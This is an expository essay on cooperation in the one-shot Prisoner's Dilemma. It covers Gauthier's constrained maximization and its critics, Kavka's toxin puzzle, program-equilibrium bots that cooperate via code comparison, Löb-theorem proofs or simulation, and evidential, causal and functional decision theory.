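Game theorists such as Binmore have objected that calling cooperation rational in a Prisoner's Dilemma contradicts the basic logic of game theory. Sugden disagrees in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. He takes payoffs to measure what a player would prefer in decisions that involve no other rational agent. If payoffs mean this, the definition of the game doesn't settle what rational players do in it, so Gauthier's claim that cooperation can be rational must be judged by his arguments.

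Parfit rejects the Inheritance Principle because it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. He borrows an example from Schelling in which a person about to face a threat takes a drug that makes him behave at random for a while. Threatening someone who can't respond to threats is pointless, so taking the drug is rational. But it doesn't follow that whatever he does under its influence is rational too. Darwall thinks Gauthier can agree, because Gauthier's claim is about dispositions to follow a principle of action, and a drugged person isn't following one.

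Threats are a harder case for Gauthier. Suppose a country deters its enemies by becoming disposed to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and an enemy attacks anyway. If the disposition was rational, the Inheritance Principle implies that it is now rational to retaliate, even though retaliation can no longer prevent anything and may kill everyone. Gauthier accepted this conclusion, but the philosophers Gregory Kavka and David Lewis found it absurd. Lewis thought that the disposition and the act should be judged separately, and that it can be rational to commit oneself to irrational behaviour.

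Gauthier replied that a fully rational person assesses her policies first and uses that assessment to decide what she should do in particular cases. Kavka granted that acting on plans has some merit, since it saves deliberation and helps people coordinate. But he thought that a rational person will reconsider a plan when the stakes are high and new information shows that it can no longer serve the purpose she adopted it for.

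Under Kavka's test, Bill could also be free not to pay if the reward is large enough, since his disposition has already got him home. But if he pays, he ends up with 2, which is more than the 0 he would have had without the disposition, whereas the country that retaliates ends up worse off than if it had never made the threat. Gauthier later made this distinction himself in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he held that one should carry out a plan only if doing so is better than never having adopted it. On this view, the country should not retaliate, but Bill should still pay. However, once Bill is safely at home, he can no longer be left in the desert, so it is unclear why he should compare paying with that outcome rather than with keeping the money, which is the alternative he actually has.

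Richard Dean defends Gauthier on this point in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization* (1997). He argues that if a policy is the best one for a certain situation, it would be perverse to call it wrong simply because the situation arises. He adds that a person gets the chance to exploit someone only when the other person has misread him. If Rose never makes mistakes, a Bill who would keep the money never gets home.

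Parfit has a more general argument against letting one theory of rationality support another. If straightforward maximization is the true theory of what it is rational to do, then constrained maximization, which conflicts with it, must be false. If straightforward maximization is not the true theory, then its support for becoming constrained counts for nothing. Dean replies that the two theories agree about parametric choices, so straightforward maximization could be right about the choice of a disposition while constrained maximization is right overall. This reply works only if choosing a disposition is parametric, which Mintoff and Franssen dispute.

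Darwall suggests that Gauthier can avoid Parfit's argument by starting from an ideal of the rational person, without using straightforward maximization to choose her disposition. An act would then be rational if such a person would do it. But Gauthier also holds that a disposition is rational because it gets its owner the most utility. Darwall asks why, if utility determines which dispositions are rational, it shouldn't directly determine which acts are.

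I think the critics have the stronger argument. Gauthier shows that people who would pay do better than people who wouldn't, as long as drivers can tell them apart. Parfit, Kavka and Lewis can all accept that. But to show that paying is also rational, Gauthier needs the Inheritance Principle, and he gives little reason to accept it to anyone who doesn't already find it convincing.

### The toxin puzzle

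Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, raises doubts about whether Bill could acquire the disposition at all. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He'll pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check your intention. If you pass, you'll get the money tomorrow morning and can keep it whether or not you drink the toxin. You aren't allowed to hire someone to force you, or have yourself hypnotised.

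Kavka thought you can't intend tonight to drink the toxin if you can see that you'll have no reason to drink it tomorrow. A million dollars is worth a day of illness, but by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. On his view, people form intentions based on their reasons for *doing* the thing, and a prize for having the intention isn't a reason of that kind.

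The puzzle leaves out several features of the hitchhiker case that may sway our judgement. One may feel that Bill owes Rose the money because she went out of her way for him and will lose by it if he cheats. Nobody loses anything if you pour the toxin away, and you never promised to drink it. The puzzle keeps only an intention that brought a benefit and an act that brings none. Gauthier's later test still favours drinking, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. People who think Bill should pay but wouldn't drink the toxin may be relying on fairness or gratitude more than on Gauthier's argument.

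If Kavka is right, Bill has the same difficulty in the desert. He wants to intend to pay, but he can foresee that he'll have no reason to when he gets home, and Rose can see that he foresees it. Gauthier made a similar objection to Lewis, saying he couldn't understand how someone could form an intention to retaliate while believing that it would be irrational to carry it out. Mintoff, drawing on Kavka, points out that if nobody can form an intention they believe it would be irrational to act on, then a person who thinks cooperation irrational can't become a constrained maximizer either. If people can get around this obstacle, perhaps by exposing themselves to influences that will change how they think, then so can the country that wants to deter an attack.

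### Persons and programs

MacIntosh finds two accounts of the cooperative disposition in Gauthier's book. In one, it is a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes Bill cooperate whatever he prefers at the time. Others can then rely on him. But according to MacIntosh, Bill's cooperation is irrational and not voluntary, even though it was rational for him to set himself up to cooperate.

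On the other account, which MacIntosh favours, Bill changes what he wants. He comes to prefer, above all else, cooperating with people who share that preference. When he gets home he pays because he wants to, and he has no reason to go back to his old preferences, since he is doing well by his new ones. His cooperation depends on whether the other person has the preference, not on whether she is going to cooperate, so the two don't end up waiting for each other.

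The problem with this solution is that the original payoffs no longer describe Bill's preferences, so he is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. MacIntosh can reply that Bill's old preferences gave him a reason to acquire the new ones. Sobel doesn't accept that this makes the new preferences rational. He thinks a preference is rational if it would survive full reflection on its object alone, leaving aside the effects of having it. For instance, someone can rationally want to be rich even if he is sure that wealth comes only to those who don't want it.

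McClennen proposes that rational people simply resolve to cooperate and then do so. He thinks this needn't go against their preferences when they act, because what someone prefers to do can depend on the plan they are carrying out. MacIntosh doubts that someone who still wants the best outcome for himself when his turn comes would have any reason to stick to his resolution.

Whichever account is right, Bill needs a way to make the change. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, criticises Gauthier for not explaining how rational agents internalise the disposition. Many people acquire it through upbringing and habit, but seldom because they have calculated the payoffs, and the process is too slow for Bill to complete while Rose waits in the car.

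A program that executes its instructions has none of these difficulties. Suppose that before his trip Bill told his bank to pay anyone who brings him home, that he can't cancel this instruction, and that Rose can read it. She drives him home and the bank pays her. Bill's only choice was whether to give the instruction, and giving it was his best option by the ordinary standard of straightforward maximization. He doesn't have to become a constrained maximizer, and nobody needs the Inheritance Principle to defend his choice. One can still argue about whether the payment is "rational", but the answer wouldn't affect any decision, because nobody is deciding whether to pay.

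This is MacIntosh's permanent mechanism, but his objection to it doesn't apply to a program. He objected that a person driven by such a mechanism isn't acting freely or rationally. That mattered because Gauthier wanted to justify morality, and so needed cooperation to be free and rational. Someone who submits a program to play a game only needs it to return the right action. The toxin puzzle goes away too. A machine instructed to drink at noon would pass the scan at midnight and drink at noon, without having to convince itself of anything in between.

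The program is protected because it doesn't reconsider. If it worked out its best action again when its turn came, it would find, like Bill at home, that it had nothing to gain by paying. Rose could read that in its code before she opened the car door. The program also needs a definite rule for recognising another cooperator.

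## The case for committing through readable programs

The simplest way for a program to recognise another cooperator is to compare the opponent's text with its own. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, takes this observation from John von Neumann's early work on computers and uses it to write a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of exact copies.

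Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, but the program itself is older. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces it to the economist Preston McAfee in 1984 and to J. V. Howard in 1988 (not the Nigel Howard who arranged conditional strategies in a hierarchy). The economist Ariel Rubinstein also discussed it in a 1998 book. The program doesn't need to be given a copy of its own text to compare with, because it can be written to reproduce its own code using a standard technique called quining.

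### Why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium

A player who switches programs can change the opponent's action as well as their own. To test whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium, we therefore have to check how each program would respond if the other were replaced. Suppose both players submit CliqueBot.

1. The two texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.
2. If Bill submits anything else, the texts differ and Rose's CliqueBot defects.
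3. Against a defector, Bill gets 0 if his new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so he has no reason to switch.
4. The same goes for Rose.

CliqueBot compares the two programs' texts without running either program, so the two can't get stuck waiting for each other. Its rule is as self-referential as the circular definition of a constrained maximizer, but a machine can check it one character at a time.

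### The folk theorem

The same method can support many other outcomes. A player's *threat point* is the lowest payoff the opponent can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the caps game it is 0 for both players, because the worst Rose can do to Bill is keep her cap, and he can then keep his.

By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, a program equilibrium can produce a pair of expected payoffs if and only if they are *feasible* and *individually rational*. Payoffs are feasible if some pair of actions produces them, with each player randomising independently if necessary. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their threat point.

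For any outcome that meets the conditions, Bill and Rose can both submit the same program, whose text describes each player's part in that outcome. The program plays its owner's part if the opponent's text is identical, and otherwise holds the opponent to their threat point. A player who submits something different therefore gets no more than their threat point, and the chosen outcome gives them at least that much. Conversely, no equilibrium of the caps game can give Bill less than 0, because he could always submit "always defect" instead.

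Theorists had already proved similar folk theorems for repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds. A program can punish a deviation in the same round because it reads the opponent's program before it acts.

The theorem covers some outcomes that Bill and Rose might not welcome. Suppose their programs specify that Rose always gives her cap and Bill gives his half the time. Bill's expected payoff is 2.5 and Rose's is 0.5. Both are above the threat point of 0, so this is a program equilibrium. If Rose knows that Bill has submitted his program, she does better to accept 0.5 than to refuse and get 0. Mutual defection also meets the conditions, since it gives each player exactly their threat point.

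### One extra space

CliqueBot's weakness is that if Rose adds a single space to her copy, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the examples of an irrelevant comment in the code and of two players who write the same program in different programming languages.

Suppose that two versions of CliqueBot, A and B, are in circulation, and that they differ only in spacing.

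| | Rose submits version A | Rose submits version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill submits version A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bill submits version B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bill and Rose both want to cooperate, and both know how, but they still have to settle on a version of the program. If he submits A and she submits B, either could fix the mismatch by switching, but if both switch, their programs still won't match. Barasz and colleagues point out that a whole population of CliqueBots could divide into groups that cooperate internally and defect against everyone else.

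A program could instead carry a list of opponents to cooperate with, but someone would have to draw up the list in advance and include only programs that will cooperate in return. The program would defect against any opponent not on the list, even one that would have cooperated with it. It also can't check whether its opponent behaves the same way it does, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

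### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

It would be better if Bill's program responded to what Rose's does, however hers is written. His program could run hers to find out, but if hers also runs his, neither may ever finish. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

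The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so "Rose's program cooperates with Bill's" becomes a statement of arithmetic, which may have a proof. A proof can establish what a program will do without going through every step. For example, one can prove that a program prints only even numbers without waiting for it to print them all.

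As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects. The most any program can get against it is therefore 2, from mutual cooperation. So if two FairBots do cooperate with each other, they are in equilibrium.

It is not obvious whether two such programs would cooperate with each other. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself, and neither is instructed to go first, so one would expect both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. He admits that he got it wrong too.

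They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It shows that arithmetic can prove a statement of the form "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* itself. So to prove *P*, it is enough to prove that *P* would be true if it were provable.

Let *A* be the statement that Bill's FairBot cooperates with Rose's, and *B* the statement that hers cooperates with his. "Provable" means provable in Peano Arithmetic, which can also carry out each of the following steps.

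1. Bill's FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that Rose's does, so if *B* is provable, then *A* is true. Likewise, if *A* is provable, then *B* is true. Both facts follow from reading the code.
2. Therefore, if *A* and *B* are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" immediately yields a proof of each.
4. Therefore, if "*A* and *B*" is provable, then "*A* and *B*" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is provable.
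6. Each FairBot's search will therefore find a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so Bill and Rose can write their FairBots in different languages. The programs can even search for proofs from different axioms, as long as both sets prove everything that some suitable shared system proves.

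The argument depends mainly on step 5, which uses Löb's theorem. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the standard proof of the theorem. Let *C* stand for "both programs cooperate".

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then *C*".
2. Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then "if Ψ is provable, then *C*" is provable as well. Arithmetic can also check a proof of Ψ and so prove that Ψ is provable. Combining the two gives a proof of *C*.
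3. Step 4 of the previous argument showed that if *C* is provable, then *C* is true. So if Ψ is provable, *C* is true.
4. This is exactly what Ψ says, and arithmetic has just proved it. So Ψ is provable.
5. From steps 3 and 4, *C* follows.

Ψ's self-reference lets a finite proof replace the apparently endless chain of the two programs reasoning about each other. The same argument can't show that two FairBots defect, because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

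Critch argues that no program could get Rose her 3 by printing "defect" at the last moment, even if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their moves simultaneously. Bill's program has finished its search by then, so the move Rose's program prints can't affect Bill's. But Bill's program has already read the program Rose submitted, and if that program were one that would defect at the last moment, the search would have found no proof of cooperation.

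### When the search has to end

FairBot, as described so far, is not quite a program, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if no proof exists, and no program can determine in general whether a statement has a proof. Critch's version therefore stops after trying every proof of up to *k* characters, and defects if none of them shows that the opponent will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It is also called DupocBot.

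The limit might seem to ruin the argument, because the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees could be too long for either program to find. Raising *k* doesn't obviously help. Because *k* is part of the code, each new limit creates a new pair of programs and a new statement to prove.

Critch solves this problem with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate. From the code, one can prove that for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then it is true. Critch's theorem then implies that *p*(*k*) is provable for every *k* above some threshold, so two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate whenever *k* is above that threshold.

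The proof fits within the limit because one general argument covers every large *k*. Applying it to a particular limit mainly requires writing down the number, which takes few characters. Raising the limit from a million to a billion gives the programs a thousand times as much room but adds only three digits to the number. DupocBots with very small limits do defect against each other, because nothing useful can be proved in ten characters. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size.

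Critch extends the result to programs with different limits and designs. Two programs will both cooperate if each cooperates whenever it can find a proof, within a sufficiently generous limit, that the other cooperates. The limit must grow with the length of the opponent's code, since longer programs generally take longer to reason about.

Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest that organisations might use similar reasoning. Suppose two clubs each have a rule that they will lend equipment to any club they know will lend to them. After inspecting each other's rulebooks, they sign a statement predicting that both will lend, and their rules then make the prediction come true. The statement is circular in the same harmless way as the FairBots' reasoning, and nobody has to enforce it as a contract. But the arrangement works only if the clubs follow their rulebooks, and their members could decide not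 to. Barasz and colleagues don't think their theorems apply straightforwardly to governments or companies.

Searching for proofs can also be slow, because the time an alphabetical search takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they can finish almost immediately. This helps most when the programs are similar enough for the same proof to work.

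### Cooperating by simulation

If Rose's program is a large neural network, Bill's program may be unable to prove anything about it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give this as a reason to look again at simulation, since a program can run code it can't analyse.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot (the grounded program for short), cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

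Suppose Bill and Rose both submit it. Bill's program either cooperates at once or runs Rose's, which either cooperates at once or runs Bill's again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain lasts more than *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. With ε = 0.1, it lasts ten runs on average and has about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting more than fifty. The probability that it never ends is 0.

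When the chain ends, the innermost program cooperates. The program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to Bill's real program. The chain that starts from Rose's real program ends the same way, so both players cooperate.

Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated game that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, and each program that copies it corresponds to a later round. He shows how the same method turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round.

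To check that the grounded program is in equilibrium with itself, suppose that Rose has submitted it and Bill is free to submit anything.

1. Let *c* be the probability that Bill's program cooperates when it runs on Rose's.
2. Rose's program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it copies a run of Bill's, which cooperates with probability *c*. In total, it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*.
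3. Bill gains 3 if Rose gives her cap and loses 1 if he gives his. His expected payoff is therefore 3[ε + (1 − ε)*c*] − *c*, which simplifies to 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c*.
4. If ε is less than 2/3, this increases with *c*, so Bill does best when his program always cooperates. That gives him 2, which he can get by submitting the grounded program too.
5. If ε is exactly 2/3, he gets 2 whatever he does. If it is larger, he does better to defect, because Rose's program cooperates too often without checking.

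The grounded program is therefore in equilibrium with itself if ε is above 0 and no more than 2/3. Oesterheld gives the same limit for a game in which every payoff is 1 higher, which doesn't change the players' incentives.

| ε | Average number of runs in a chain when both submit the grounded program | Bill's payoff if he always defects | Rose's payoff if he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
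| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.4 | −0.8 |

Unlike CliqueBot and FairBot, the grounded program is slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chains longer.

Running Bill's program on test inputs gave Rose no protection if the program could tell a test from the real game. The grounded program avoids this problem by giving Bill's program the same input it receives in the real game. His program can't cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the game, except by chance.

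### What simulation cannot do

A single run of a program that randomises can mislead, because it shows only one thing the program might do. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a trust game. Rose has $3, which she can keep or send to Bill. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bill either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose Rose's program runs Bill's once and sends the money if that run returns the $4. Bill can then gain by submitting a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. Rose's program sends the money with probability 0.75, and when it does, Bill gets $3 on average. His expected payoff is $2.25, compared with $2 if his program always returned the $4.

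Rose can prevent this by having her program run Bill's twice and send the money only if it is fair both times. The chance of passing both tests is about 0.56, so Bill's trick now earns him only about $1.69, and his best choice is to be fair every time. His program can be "always return $4", which never runs Rose's program, so the two programs can't get stuck in an infinite loop.

Simulation has a more serious problem when there are three or more players. If each program usually runs both of the others, one simulation leads to two, then four, and the number can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with ε = 0.1, the probability that the process stops is at most one in nine.

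They fix this by having each program draw a random depth before it simulates anything. The program then controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that they draw smaller depths and the simulation has to end. If all the players' programs share a source of random numbers, this method produces a folk theorem almost as broad as Tennenholtz's. The main difference is that each player must get strictly more than their threat point.

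Without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove this with a game about three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If the other two each hire a lawyer, all three pirates get 9 instead, but hiring only one lawyer makes no difference.

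Tennenholtz's theorem implies that some program equilibrium has all three cooperating, since the other two pirates can limit a deviator to at most 9. But suppose the first pirate's program defects only when its random numbers give it a deep chain of simulations. Another program can detect the defection only if its own chain is deeper. The depths are independent, so often only one of the other two pirates hires a lawyer, and the defector keeps the 14. Cooper and colleagues show that programs that use their opponents' code only by running it can't sustain full cooperation here, unless they might punish a defector by never stopping.

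This limit doesn't affect Bill and Rose. Cooper and colleagues show that separate random numbers are enough whenever each player's payoff is a sum of independent contributions from the players' actions. The caps game has this form, since getting Rose's cap always adds 3 to Bill's payoff and giving his own always subtracts 1.

### Do the two approaches work together?

A new design improves little on CliqueBot if it cooperates only with players who chose the same design. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that a proof-searching FairBot and the grounded program cooperate with each other.

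1. If it is provable that Rose's program cooperates, then Bill's does, because that is its rule.
2. If Bill's program cooperates, then Rose's does too, since it either cooperates outright or copies him.
3. So if it is provable that Rose's program cooperates, then it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable. Bill's program finds the proof and cooperates, and Rose's program also cooperates.

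Rose's program randomises, but the proof covers every random number it might draw. Playing against the grounded program is like playing against a copy of oneself. For the bounded DupocBot, the search limit must also be large enough, though Oesterheld's note mostly sets this detail aside.

| Program | When it cooperates | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against the other programs in the table |
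|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The opponent's text is identical | Defects | Defects |
| DupocBot | It finds a proof, within its limit, that the opponent cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with the grounded program only |
| Grounded program | With probability ε, and otherwise if the opponent cooperates in a simulation | Cooperates | Cooperates with DupocBot, and with CliqueBot only with probability ε |

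Oesterheld proves the same for two more designs. One, from Critch, Dennis and Russell, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The other is PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues. It also requires evidence that the opponent would defect against "always defect", so that it doesn't cooperate with unconditional cooperators. The grounded program would fail a strict version of this test because it cooperates with defectors with probability ε, so Oesterheld has PrudentBot accept opponents that defect against "always defect" often enough. Any two of the four designs then cooperate and are in equilibrium, but CliqueBot is incompatible with all of them.

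This removes much of the coordination problem that CliqueBot created. Bill and Rose no longer need to agree on a text, or even on a method.

### Why mutual defection remains possible

Readable programs add cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, since no program can earn more than 0 against "always defect".

DupocBot does make it cheap to try for cooperation. Suppose both players choose between DupocBot, with a high limit, and "always defect".

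| | Rose submits DupocBot | Rose submits "always defect" |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill submits DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bill submits "always defect"** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Unlike a translucent constrained maximizer, DupocBot never gets −1. In this table, Bill should prefer it to "always defect" if there is any chance that Rose has submitted DupocBot too, and he loses nothing if she hasn't. The comparison would change if he expected to meet unconditional cooperators, since "always defect" gets 3 against them and DupocBot gets only 2.

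The players may also disagree about which cooperative outcome to aim for. Suppose Bill submits the program under which Rose always gives her cap and he gives his half the time, while Rose submits DupocBot. Her program can't prove that his will cooperate, so it defects. His program defects too, because her program's text doesn't match. Both players would have preferred either plan to this result. Barasz and colleagues list such bargaining problems among the open questions for games with several attractive outcomes.

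They also deny that their results show that rational players will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly enormous computations.

Equilibrium reasoning also assumes that Bill can predict how his program will behave against Rose's. Critch, Dennis and Russell doubt that designers can do this yet. They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, and around 95 percent wrongly expected them to defect, even after discussing it in small groups.

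People make the opposite mistake about a program that cooperates unless it can prove, within its limit, that its opponent will defect. This program sounds friendlier than DupocBot, and it never exploits anyone. But Löb's theorem applies to it as well, with defection in place of cooperation. When the limits are large, each of two such programs proves that the other will defect, so both defect. If Bill and Rose both chose this program for its generosity, they would get 0 each, instead of the 2 each they would get with two DupocBots.

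## The case for cooperating without a prior commitment

Two FairBots cooperate because each can examine the other and neither changes after its author submits it. The fourth view, that Bill may have reason to cooperate with someone who thinks as he does, requires neither condition. On this view, Bill's reason to cooperate comes from Rose's choice depending on how he decides, which can happen even if she doesn't read his program.

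### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter describes a letter he sent to twenty friends for a June 1983 magazine column. Each friend had to choose once, for real money, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairing with each of the other nineteen. If both cooperated, each got $3, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Hofstadter asked his friends not to consult anyone and hoped they would reason as follows.

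1. Everyone faces the same problem, and everyone is using reason alone to solve it.
2. If reason settles the answer, all rational players will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39.
3. So either everyone cooperates and gets $57, or everyone defects and gets $19.
4. Each player prefers $57, so each should cooperate.

He calls players *superrational* if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so. He thinks they should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 also revises her view of what her classmates probably wrote, even though her correction doesn't affect their answers.

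Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Even the cooperators mostly disappointed Hofstadter. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, came close to the intended argument. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He worked out that defecting would pay best against that number, as it would against any fixed number. Hofstadter complains that Buresh used his own mind to predict what everyone else would choose, then made his final choice as if it had no bearing on theirs.

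The weak point in the argument is the move from step 3 to step 4. Someone who accepts the dominance argument can also agree that all rational players will do the same thing, but hold that they will all defect. To reach step 4, a player has to suppose that if he had chosen differently, the others would have too, which the other side denies. The experiment can't settle that dispute, but it shows that twenty clever people given the same letter did not all reason alike.

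That premise is harder to deny in the copy game, where Bill and an exact replica of him sit in identical rooms and are certain to make the same choice. The essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the copy needn't be exact. The replica could have different hair, because all that matters is that the two decide about this game in the same way. Two runs of one deterministic program on the same input meet that condition.

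### How likely a match has to be

Most opponents are not copies, so suppose that Rose takes the same action as Bill with probability *m*, whichever action he takes. If he gives his cap, he expects 2*m* − (1 − *m*), or 3*m* − 1. If he keeps it, he expects 3(1 − *m*). The two are equal when *m* is 2/3, and above that he expects more from cooperating.

| Probability of a match | Bill's expected payoff if he cooperates | If he defects |
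|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

In general, the probability must be at least (*T* − *S*)/(*T* − *S* + *R* − *P*). With Hofstadter's dollar payoffs, this is 5/7, or about 71 percent. With prison terms of zero, one, two and three years, it is 75 percent, the figure in *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

The calculation needs two probabilities: that Rose cooperates given that Bill does, and that she cooperates given that he doesn't. Getting her cap is worth 3 to Bill and he loses 1 by giving his own, so cooperating is better for him when the first probability exceeds the second by more than 1/3. The rate at which people make the same choice is a poor estimate of *m* because it doesn't separate these two cases. If 90 percent of people defect whatever Bill does, two strangers will match 82 percent of the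 time, but Bill's chance of a match is 90 percent if he defects and 10 percent if he cooperates. Rose is equally likely to cooperate either way, so he should keep his cap.

### The objection that matching is not influence

The calculation follows *evidential decision theory*, which ranks actions by how well a person would expect to do on learning that they had taken each one. *Causal decision theory* ranks them by what they would bring about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the difference to how each theory defines independence between a state of the world and the player's action. Evidential theorists require the state to be equally probable whichever action the player takes, while causal theorists require only that the action doesn't affect the state.

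In the copy game, nothing Bill does in his room affects the other room, so the causal theorist relies on the dominance argument and defects.

Causal theorists have good examples of people mistaking a sign of success for a cause of it. In one from *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, nine out of ten people with a lucky palm do well in life, and someone concludes that he should have surgery on his hand. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) recount David Lewis's charge that evidential theorists follow an irrational policy of "managing the news", which they find questionable. Someone who wants to know how well he will do if he performs an act has reason to consider only worlds in which he performs it, and how likely everything else is in those worlds.

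Lewis and the political scientist Steven Brams noticed in the 1970s that the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles *Newcomb's problem*. In that problem, an excellent predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. People who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million, yet taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

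Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft on an explanatory website, quotes the philosopher James Joyce's answer to the question of why causal theorists aren't rich if they are so rational. In his example of Newcomb's problem, Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Rachel can admit that she would like to be the type of person for whom the predictor leaves a million dollars, but she wishes for Irene's options without endorsing Irene's choice. The million was never there for Rachel to take, so leaving the $1,000 would only have made her poorer.

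### Choosing the output of a procedure

Some newer theories are meant to keep the causal theorist's sensible answer about palms while still recommending cooperation with a copy. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation that may run in more than one place. He and Nate Soares later developed a version called *functional decision theory*, in which the agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017).

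In the copy game, the answer takes four steps.

1. The procedure that Bill is using to decide is running in both rooms.
2. If it returns "cooperate", it does so in both rooms, and Bill gets 2.
3. If it returns "defect", it does so in both rooms, and he gets 0.
4. It should therefore return "cooperate".

Steps 2 and 3 would be the same if the second room held a program that predicted Bill's choice by running his procedure. The argument doesn't depend on whether the procedure runs in a twin, in an opponent's model of Bill or in Bill himself tomorrow.

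The functional and evidential theories differ over Arbital's example of a cat. Suppose that a parasite makes people fonder of cats, and that Bill meets a cat that certainly doesn't carry it. If he strokes the cat, an observer will think it 10 percent more likely that he is infected. The evidential theorist doesn't stroke the cat, because doing so would be evidence of infection. But whether Bill is infected doesn't depend on the output of his decision procedure, so the functional theorist strokes the cat, as the causal theorist does.

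| Theory | Against an exact copy | Against someone whose choice is unrelated | Stroke the cat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Cooperate | Defect | No |
| Causal | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Functional | Cooperate | Defect | Yes |

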